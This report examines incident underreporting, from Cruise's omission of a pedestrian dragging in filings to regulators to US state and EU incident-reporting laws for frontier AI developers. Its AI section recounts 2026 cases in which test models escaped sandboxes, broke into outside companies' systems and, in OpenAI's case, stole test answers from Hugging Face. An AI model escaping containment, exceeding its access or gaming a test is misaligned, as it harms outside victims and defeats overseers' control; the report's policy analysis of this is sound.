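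Even good equipment misses many crashes. NHTSA found, in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024, that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes in police records. Many of the others are too minor for the federal order to cover, but it does cover some, such as a collision with a cyclist that sets off no airbag. Robotaxi operators, by contrast, have cameras all around the car and staff who monitor it remotely, so they probably learn of almost every scrape.

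Mislabeling a system can also distort the figures, because driver assistance and automated driving have different reporting thresholds. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have reported each as the other, and it is working with them to correct the data.

### What Cruise told the regulators

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her at up to 7 miles per hour.

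The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what happened next for Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, and executives spent the night trying to correct them. "We are under siege," one wrote. The executives had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the Cruise car dragged her. At 3:45 a.m. a director told colleagues on an internal channel that the car had moved again. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with regulators.

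Cruise's plan for those meetings was to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Different authorities came away knowing different things:

- **NHTSA** saw a video that suffered from connection problems. The presenter paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. At 2:37 it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the form asks for "post-crash details".
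- **California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)**, which licenses self-driving cars, says that its video ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, but could not establish for certain which version it showed. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.
- **The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC)**, which regulates paid rides, got a phone call. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the caller told an analyst that the car had stopped immediately on impact. Cruise sent the full video on 19 October. Its employees say the CPUC had earlier declined an offer to see it.
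- **San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies** saw the full video on 3 October without technical trouble and discussed the dragging, according to Cruise's employees.

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the written report. A senior lawyer whose approval he needed did know, but nobody discussed adding it to the report. For the follow-up report a week later, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates, in particular on the woman's condition. One replied that there was no news, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal wrote that there were "no updates". Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM had urged it to.

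### Was it deliberate?

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators. It also recorded second-hand accounts that people at Cruise were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

In a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise went further than its lawyers had and accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The admission is hard to reconcile with a series of innocent mistakes, although companies sometimes admit more than they believe to avoid a trial.

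However, Cruise sent NHTSA the full video an hour before filing the incomplete report, which it was unlikely to do if it wanted to keep the dragging secret. Perhaps nobody planned to hide the dragging permanently, but several people were content not to point it out.

Cruise saw regulatory attention as a punishment. When NHTSA told the company it would open an investigation, staff prepared notes that called such investigations "punitive means to gather information" and "reputationally harmful". They wrote the notes after Cruise had left out the dragging, so the notes don't prove why it did, but they suggest that C, the cost of reporting, included much more than fines.

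### Punishment for the crash and for the omission

| Date | Consequence | For the car's behaviour | For the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DMV suspends driverless permits | Yes | Yes |
| November 2023 | Recall of all 950 cars to update software | Yes | No |
| By June 2024 | $8 million settlement with the pedestrian | Yes | No |
| June 2024 | $112,500 penalty from the CPUC | No | Yes |
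| September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA | No | Yes |
| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | No | Yes |

Fortune (2024) reported the recall, and SFist (2024) reported the settlement. The three penalties for the omission total $2,112,500, about a quarter of what Cruise paid the woman it injured.

The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. This was the maximum under one section of the law, though Claims Journal (2024) described it as the maximum the commission could impose. The commission's earlier ruling had also cited a section that allows up to $100,000 per offence, but that section may not have applied.

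NHTSA's *Consent Order* penalised Cruise for the two incomplete reports and left NHTSA free to act separately on the safety of the cars. Cruise also reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. For two years it had to report its cars' mileage in each area, software updates and known traffic violations to NHTSA. The mileage allows NHTSA to calculate a crash rate, which it can't do from crash reports alone.

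The suspension was probably the most damaging sanction, and it is the hardest to classify because the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for it: the cars were unsafe, because one had moved with a person underneath it, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing this. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, as the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* explains, but it could no longer offer driverless rides in the state.

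Whether Cruise would have lost less by being honest depends on what the DMV would have done about the driving alone. Suppose that losing the permits cost Cruise $100 million (an invented figure). If the DMV would have suspended them anyway, that loss belongs in C, and K, the extra penalty for concealment, was only the $2.1 million in fines. The threshold C / (C + K) is then 100/102.1, or 98%, so the fines gave Cruise very little extra reason to be candid. But if the DMV would have let an honest company keep operating, the loss of the permits was also a penalty for concealment, and K was $102.1 million.

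Nobody can know which is right, but the DMV's anger suggests the omission mattered. At a meeting on 16 October, one official said Cruise had "misled" them. Either way, Cruise had little to gain from silence, because the facts were almost certain to come out. The car had filmed everything, a contractor had taken over 100 photos and videos at the scene, and other city agencies knew.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. It cited the cost of expanding the business and growing competition, so the company's end was not simply a punishment for the crash or the omission.

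### What changed in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA loosened its order with effect from June 2025, saying that it wanted to keep the safety benefits and reduce unnecessary burdens:

| | Order of 2023 | Order of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within 1 day | Within 5 days |
| Driver-assistance crash whose only listed consequence is a tow-away | Report | No report |
| Minor crash with automated driving | Report any property damage | Report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, with some exceptions |

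Crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist still need a report within five days. So do crashes in which a vehicle is towed away, if the car had an automated driving system. One exception to the $1,000 threshold is for crashes that involve no vehicle other than the self-driving car.

The longer deadline gives a company more time to find out what happened, which might have helped the paralegal at Cruise. But it doesn't guarantee a complete report, since his second report came a week after the first and repeated the omission. To apply the $1,000 threshold, the company has to estimate the damage, which is a judgement like the one about disengagements. A scraped bumper might cost $900 or $1,100 to repair. Because the thresholds changed, a lower count after June 2025 may not reflect fewer crashes.

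Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items from the public: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA still sees all three. Cruise failed to mention the dragging in its narrative, and outsiders cannot compare a confidential narrative with a video or a witness's account. Tesla has claimed confidentiality for the narratives of its robotaxi crashes.

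A company can now face fines of up to $27,874 per day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and in 2026 NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years.

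California has moved in the other direction, with rules adopted on 28 April 2026 that expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains that companies must also report more about system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. A car can record hard braking automatically, so reports of it depend less on a company's judgement than reports of disengagements do.

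The earlier rules had a gap. Cruise concluded that it did not have to send the DMV a written report of the October 2023 crash, because it understood the requirement to cover only cars on a testing permit, and this car was operating under a permit for commercial service.

The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or keep its cars off the road in bad weather. A company that expects such a restriction instead of a full suspension has less to fear from reporting a serious crash. The CPUC's separate reporting requirements, which it expanded in November 2024, still apply, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

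### Do crash counts punish good detection?

Companies object that raw counts are misleading. A company with 2,000 cars will normally have more crashes than one with 50, and the federal order requires a report even if another driver hits a self-driving car stopped at a red light. Raw counts also make companies whose cars detect every scrape look less safe. These objections are sound, but they are better reasons to add mileage and details of each crash than to collect fewer reports.

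Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and advocates for safety, welcomed the 2025 decision to keep the crash-reporting order but said the new version dropped some reports and did not "meaningfully address underreporting". The law firm Sidley also judged that the amendment significantly eased some reporting duties, though it left the order's basic structure in place.

The advocates' case is strongest for driver assistance. If a driver-assistance system repeatedly steers cars into barriers at speeds too low to set off the airbags, tow-aways could be the first sign of the problem. For automated driving, losing reports of minor dents seems less serious in itself. But the severity ratio, which exposed the missing injuries at Network Rail, compares minor incidents with serious ones, so a higher reporting threshold makes that check less useful.

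Comparisons with human drivers have the opposite bias. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of property-damage crashes and about a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police. A robotaxi company that reports nearly every crash can therefore look worse than human drivers even if its cars crash less often.

Insurance claims avoid part of this problem because the person who suffered the damage makes the claim. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with those against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 9 property damage claims, compared with 78 expected for human drivers over the same distance, and 2 injury claims, compared with 26 expected. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars cause less harm for which they are liable, though it comes partly from Waymo itself. The study does not show what share of crashes companies report to NHTSA,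 because it did not compare claims with crash reports.

Police and hospital records could help measure that share, as hospital bills did for falls in nursing homes. But hospital staff rarely know whether software was steering the car, and police officers may have only the driver's account. This is less of a problem for robotaxis, which are easy to recognise.

Outside sources have already revealed incidents missing from company reports. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise in October 2023, it listed four incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two were known only from social media posts. Cruise may not have had to report those two, but NHTSA considered them relevant to whether the cars were safe around pedestrians.

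## Incident reporting by developers of advanced AI

When an AI model misbehaves inside the company that built it, often only the company knows, whereas witnesses and the police can record a self-driving car's crash in the street. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. California was the only American state with a law in force that required such companies to report incidents, and it is doubtful that the law covered these break-ins. New York and Illinois will apply similar laws from 1 January 2027. All three laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that the official count could be zero despite all of the 2026 break-ins.

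### What the state laws require

The laws apply to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the first of these laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
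- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone build a biological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or by escaping its developer's control.

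The first three categories require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of a company's most powerful model but nobody had yet been hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident. An official analysis for the California Assembly shows that amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, copy California's definition. They differ from it mainly in their deadlines and penalties:

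| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
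| Exempt from public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own protection for employees who speak up | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The starting dates come from a law firm's comparison of the three laws, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed the final version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version left out the whistleblower protections and outside audits that earlier drafts had contained (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois included both in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, and became the first state to require independent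 audits of these developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The deadlines also start at different moments. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A developer that hasn't decided whether an event qualifies could argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts running once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by putting off that decision.

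A report in California can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. Developers can add to a report later but don't have to. New York's new office can write further rules, which Wiley notes could require more information after an incident.

### The European rules

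The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
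- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, so Europe does not wait for the large-scale harm that defines a catastrophic risk in the American laws.

A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act itself requires companies to report whether or not they have signed.

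Officials who receive the reports must keep them confidential, and EU whistleblower law protects employees who reveal breaches of the Act. From 2 August 2026, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to failures to report and to most other breaches of a developer's duties, so the Act has no separate, heavier penalty for concealment.

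### What a company risks by reporting

None of the three state laws fines a company for having an incident. They do allow fines when a company breaks its own published safety rules, which every large developer must have, and an incident report could reveal that it did. The maximum fine is the same as for failing to report.

The state laws also don't bar officials from using a report against the company that files it. In Illinois, reports go directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the law's penalties. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, who has the same power there. American aviation separated these roles by having NASA, which cannot punish anyone, collect the reports.

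The fines for failing to report are small. They apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these laws if they don't. By comparison, the European maximum would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

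Whether $1 million is enough depends on whether reports are confidential. Suppose an incident would cost a company a hypothetical $50 million in lost customers and lawsuits if the public learned of it. If reporting the incident made it public, the threshold C / (C + K) would be 50/51, so hiding it would be cheaper unless discovery was at least 98% likely.

California keeps the report confidential, so filing it need not cause that loss. The victim or an employee might still reveal the incident, but this could happen whether or not the company reports it. So the company only has to compare the cost of filing, including lawyers' time and the risk that officials will start asking questions, with the expected fine for not filing. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected fine is $500,000, and filing is the better choice if it costs less than that. Confidentiality can therefore make a small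 fine effective, but only if companies trust the state to keep the reports secret and not to use them against the companies.

Employees could reveal what a company leaves out of its incident reports. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against staff who warn the authorities of a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers there must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a problem have to rely on general whistleblower law.

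The laws do less about companies that avoid looking for incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) warns that companies have an incentive to skip a risk assessment, or do it badly, if their duty to report depends on it and the law doesn't say how thorough it must be. California requires large developers to submit summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also describe how they make such assessments, but they can choose the method.

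Illinois's audits could help, because a good auditor might notice missing reports. Auditors must examine the company's internal controls, and the company's safety framework has to explain how it identifies incidents. But the act requires auditors to check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and public disclosures, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The act does not tell auditors to search the company's records for incidents and compare them with what it reported.

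### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. It had been testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. According to Arnold and Llerena, this was the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by systems not yet available to the public.

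OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, as far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, but it did so after Hugging Face, the victim, had publicly reported the attack and was presumably trying to trace it. A company whose incident is already public has much less to gain from silence than one whose incident nobody else has noticed, so the disclosure is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an incident that stayed inside its own systems.

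California's law was in force. Arnold and Llerena ruled out the three categories that require harm, which left the one about deception. They divided it into three questions:

- Did the models deceive OpenAI? They got around its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide this.
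- Did it happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour? Arguably yes, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skills in a closed environment and apparently did not expect an attack on a real company.
- Did it show a materially increased catastrophic risk? This was the hardest condition to meet. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which is a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion.

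An incident has to meet all three conditions, so Arnold and Llerena concluded that the duty to report was unclear. They also criticised the definition's logic because a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, until someone has investigated. Yet the law doesn't require the report that might prompt an investigation until those questions are answered.

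The wording also leaves companies room to reclassify events. An engineer may describe an event as deception while a lawyer describes it as an unusual way to finish a task, without either being dishonest. The company is the first to decide whether the event qualifies, and if it decides against reporting, the state may never learn of the decision and so be unable to review it.

The case for a mandatory report is stronger under the European code, which lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that must be reported within five days. But the Act's definition requires serious harm, and it is uncertain whether the damage to Hugging Face was severe enough.

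### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

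In August, Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's case followed in September, and The Indian Express reported it in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

If Anthropic was right that its models hid nothing, its incidents probably fell outside the deception category. Without death, injury or catastrophic harm, they would not fit the other categories either. The duty to report would then depend on whether the company judged its own model deceptive, even though a model that recklessly enters a stranger's computer system is dangerous whether or not it tries to hide what it did.

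It is unclear why so many cases came to light together. The models may only recently have become good enough at hacking to get into real systems by mistake. The Hugging Face breach may also have led other companies to search their test records, in which case some earlier incidents had gone unreported because nobody had looked. Disclosing an incident may also have become less damaging to a company once a competitor had done so first. Each explanation fits the sequence of events, and more than one could be true.

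All of these incidents affected outside organisations, which could have noticed them and complained. A model that deceives its developer or disables a monitor on the company's own servers affects no one outside the company. Outsiders then have almost no chance of discovering the incident unless an employee speaks up, so the public cases may not represent what happens inside these companies. At least one public report came from an outside source, when British government testers reported an incident involving a Claude model that was separate from the four Anthropic described.

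The consequence Arnold and Llerena describe for OpenAI is scrutiny. AI researchers, policy specialists and employees of OpenAI and its competitors began to analyse the incident online. They wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. Arnold and Llerena mention no fine, but they wrote within days of the disclosure.

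They point out that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that say less. OpenAI was criticised for the gaps in its summary, whereas a company that published nothing would have had no summary to criticise. This scrutiny made C in the reporting decision greater than zero even without a fine. We don't know how large C was or whether it will make companies less open next time. The later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google suggest that it didn't stop every company from reporting, but we can't tell from them how many other incidents companies kept to themselves.

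### The bills in Congress

Unlike the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would include a limited promise not to use a report against the company that files it. Representative Moran introduced the bill on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026), a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

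Developers would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, counted from when they know, or reasonably believe, that a reportable event has occurred. Nobody would have to be hurt. The list includes:

- attempts by a model to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- theft of model weights, and attempted theft that had a realistic chance of success;
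- dangerous new abilities, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development;
- near misses in which only luck, or someone outside the company, prevented serious harm.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as unauthorised access. The bill exempts behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had not designed its test to make models break into another company.

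A report could not serve as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no government could use its contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to prevent a danger to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting law itself. The developer would also remain liable for anything others could prove from independent sources.

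The penalty for failing to report would be much larger than in the state laws, up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, or $60 million over 30 days. Like Denmark's aviation law, the bill would reduce the consequences of reporting an incident and increase the consequences of concealing one.

The bill's protection is broader than a just culture would normally allow, because it has no exclusion for recklessness or deliberate violations. If a company knowingly ran a dangerous test and reported the result, prosecutors would have to find other evidence, which may be scarce because the company holds the records. Companies might also doubt the promise of protection, because almost any restriction on a developer could be called a measure to protect public safety and so fall under the first exception. The bill does not protect employees. The Secretary would have to inform congressional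 leaders of reports, but the public would not see them.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a wider system of federal oversight (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were also negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, that draft could replace the three state reporting duties before two of them take effect.

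Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills, including one with incident-reporting and audit requirements, had cleared committee by 17 September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

All three state laws let a developer meet its state duty by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, so its records would remain complete.

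### Should the law require reports of near misses?

AI companies have argued for a narrow duty to report incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, distinguishes compulsory incident reports from the voluntary exchange of safety information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that voluntary exchange quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive disadvantage. It adds that companies would "rationally limit what they share" if telling a competitor about a flaw also obliged them to tell the government.

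The Forum therefore wants precise definitions of reportable incidents, tied to specific thresholds or kinds of harm, and thinks that near misses and early warnings usually belong in voluntary channels. A broad duty could overwhelm officials with minor reports, and vague terms would lead companies to report different things, so their figures could not be compared. The Forum also warns against short deadlines that a company could meet only if it had already found the cause.

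Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says that the exchange led to concrete safety improvements in its first year, but it doesn't give examples or say how many reports were shared.

Evidence from Danish aviation and Network Rail suggests that fear of punishment discourages reporting. The Forum makes this point about voluntary sharing, but it doesn't follow that official reports should exclude near misses. A law could require companies to report near misses and protect those that do, as Moran's bill would. The Forum's members also have an obvious interest in a narrow reporting duty.

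Its warning about the volume of reports is more convincing. The FAA struggled to investigate a flood of automatic alerts, and hospitals often failed to act on the harm they had recorded. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a duty to report serious near misses would overwhelm a government office only if it were very badly written.

Arnold and Llerena would start from what the government and the public most need to learn. They suggest that developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or show that safety measures failed. They would include model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. They would define incidents narrowly when the required disclosure is demanding and more broadly when the report is only a few lines long.

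To limit the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena propose regular reports for most events and fast ones only for emergencies. A company dealing with an ongoing incident could send a brief notice first and the details afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has also argued for regular reports, because a deadline tied to a model's release encourages rushed assessments. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem.

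Arnold and Llerena agree with the Forum that companies need clear rules on confidentiality. Their main disagreement with the Forum is about who should decide what is important. Under the Forum's approach, the companies would choose which near misses to share and with whom. Arnold and Llerena want an agency that can change the list as it learns more and investigate when a report gives too little detail.

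### Reports from people outside the company

Another approach is to collect reports from people who do not work for the developer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that independent researchers who test AI models risk losing their accounts or being sued, because companies' terms of service often forbid the methods they need. They proposed that companies promise not to punish research done in good faith. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, recommends standardized flaw reports and a way to send each one to every developer whose models might share the flaw.

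These proposals would help most with models that outsiders can use. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model inside OpenAI, which independent researchers could not have tested without the company's permission. Government testers and auditors with access to a company's systems could do some of that testing. Arnold and Llerena suggest that outside auditors also investigate incidents after they happen, which could answer many of the questions that OpenAI's summary left open.

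Victims are another possible source. All three state laws require a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. California's is already open to the public and to developers, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's web page for the reporting portal. Hugging Face could have used it in July 2026. California must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. If it reviewed them consistently, it could check whether the developer had reported the same event.

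### What confidential reports leave out

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but it also prevents people outside government from learning which companies have had incidents. Someone choosing between two AI products cannot find out whether either developer has reported a loss of control. The public also cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report in California about the Hugging Face breach.

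Arnold and Llerena value public discussion because many of the people who can analyse an AI incident work outside government. They credit outside experts with identifying the most important questions about the breach within days. A short confidential statement to an emergency-management office would have given those experts nothing to analyse. They also criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. A state agency may lack the staff or authority to respond to a national security risk, and the federal government may never see the warning.

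Publishing everything would have drawbacks too. Details of a vulnerability could help attackers before companies have fixed it, and the number of Danish aviation reports halved after the regulator had to make them public. NASA handles a similar problem by publishing reports without names. Anonymity is easier to preserve when a report could have come from any of thousands of pilots than when it could have come from only six or seven companies. If an anonymous summary described a model that broke out of a test and attacked a website that hosts AI models, every reader would know which company was involved.

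California plans to publish less than NASA does. Its first summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of official reports. New York's first summary is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Each state will anonymise and combine the incident information in its summaries, which may not include information that would compromise trade secrets or security.

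Starting on the same date, California's Attorney General must publish a separate summary of employees' reports. The two summaries could provide a rough check on each other. If employees warned of many dangers in a year when companies reported no incidents, that would be a reason to look more closely, although employees can also report dangers that do not meet the definition of an incident.

### Why more recorded incidents may not mean more danger

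Public databases already count AI incidents, but they depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects publicly described events, mostly from news stories. The OECD's monitor searches the news automatically. Both include harms such as faked videos and faulty facial recognition, so their totals cannot be compared with a count of critical safety incidents. A problem that a company notices in its own logs and fixes the same day won't appear in either database unless someone tells a journalist.

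Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counts 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. AI could have become more dangerous, but the count would also have risen by that much if people had used AI 56% more at the same risk per use. Or the number of incidents could have stayed the same while the share that reached the database rose, for example from 18% to 28%, perhaps because more journalists were covering AI.

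An incident rate would be more informative than a total, but there is no agreed denominator for AI. Aviation can use flights, and self-driving cars can use miles. The number of AI users is a poor fit because it includes people who ask for recipes, while the incidents of summer 2026 happened in tests with no outside users. Hours of work by AI agents might be better for those incidents, but an hour spent editing a spreadsheet carries less risk than an hour spent trying to break into a server, and companies do not publish comparable figures for either.

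There is also no established independent count of what happens inside developers' systems. An AI company usually controls both the model and the logs, and it can decide how long to keep the logs. Victims, employees and government testers have each exposed, or could expose, part of what the companies' reports leave out, but nobody has compared their information with those reports the way inspectors compared hospital bills with nursing-home records.

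California's first summary may therefore be hard to interpret. If it reports no incidents, that could be because no frontier model caused death, injury or catastrophic harm in the state's first year of reporting, or because companies decided their incidents did not qualify or did not look for them.

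## What the cases share, and which reporting designs hold up

In each of these cases, the people or organisations that supplied the figures had something to lose from them.

| Case | Who reports | What a report costs them | How the figures improved | What exposed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller errors at Dallas | Controllers, supervisors, managers | Time off radar duty, retraining, a worse record for the facility | Not looking, then reclassification | A whistleblower and radar recordings | Compulsory replays, new managers, an outside team to classify errors |
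| Injuries at Network Rail | Staff and contractors | Awards, league-table points, overtime, contracts | Non-reporting and reclassification | The severity ratio | Almost all injury targets abolished, bonuses separated from accident rates |
| Hospital infections | Hospital billing staff | A lower payment for the patient's stay | Reclassification and non-reporting | Infection teams' counts and medical records | A larger penalty, based on the infection teams' counts |
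| Nursing-home falls | The homes | Fewer stars and, from 2027, lower payments | Non-reporting | Hospital bills | A new measure that uses hospital bills |
| Banks' trading risk | The banks | More capital | Low estimates and softer models | Later trading losses | Estimates based on a crisis, tests for each trading desk |
| Weak financial controls | Company managers | Lawsuits, dismissals, dearer loans | Non-reporting | Later corrections to the accounts | A less demanding audit standard |
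| The Cruise crash | Company staff and lawyers | Investigations, lost permits, bad publicity | Leaving the dragging out of reports | The car's video and other agencies | Fuller reports and mileage data for two years |
| AI break-ins | AI developers | Public scrutiny, possible lawsuits | Narrow legal definitions; no proven concealment | In one case, the victim's announcement | More state laws from 2027 |

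People discovered these problems through a second source, such as a recording or a hospital bill, or by comparing minor injuries with serious ones, rather than by watching the headline figure. The official punishment was often small. Medicare's first infection rule changed only about 70 payments a year, and having to travel to headquarters was enough to deter some section managers at Network Rail.

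When a reform blocked one way of hiding incidents, people also tended to find another. Once managers at Dallas had to replay recordings, for example, they relabelled the incidents they saw. If a count stays low after a reform, it is worth checking whether people have found a new way to keep incidents out of it.

### Do low counts go with greater danger?

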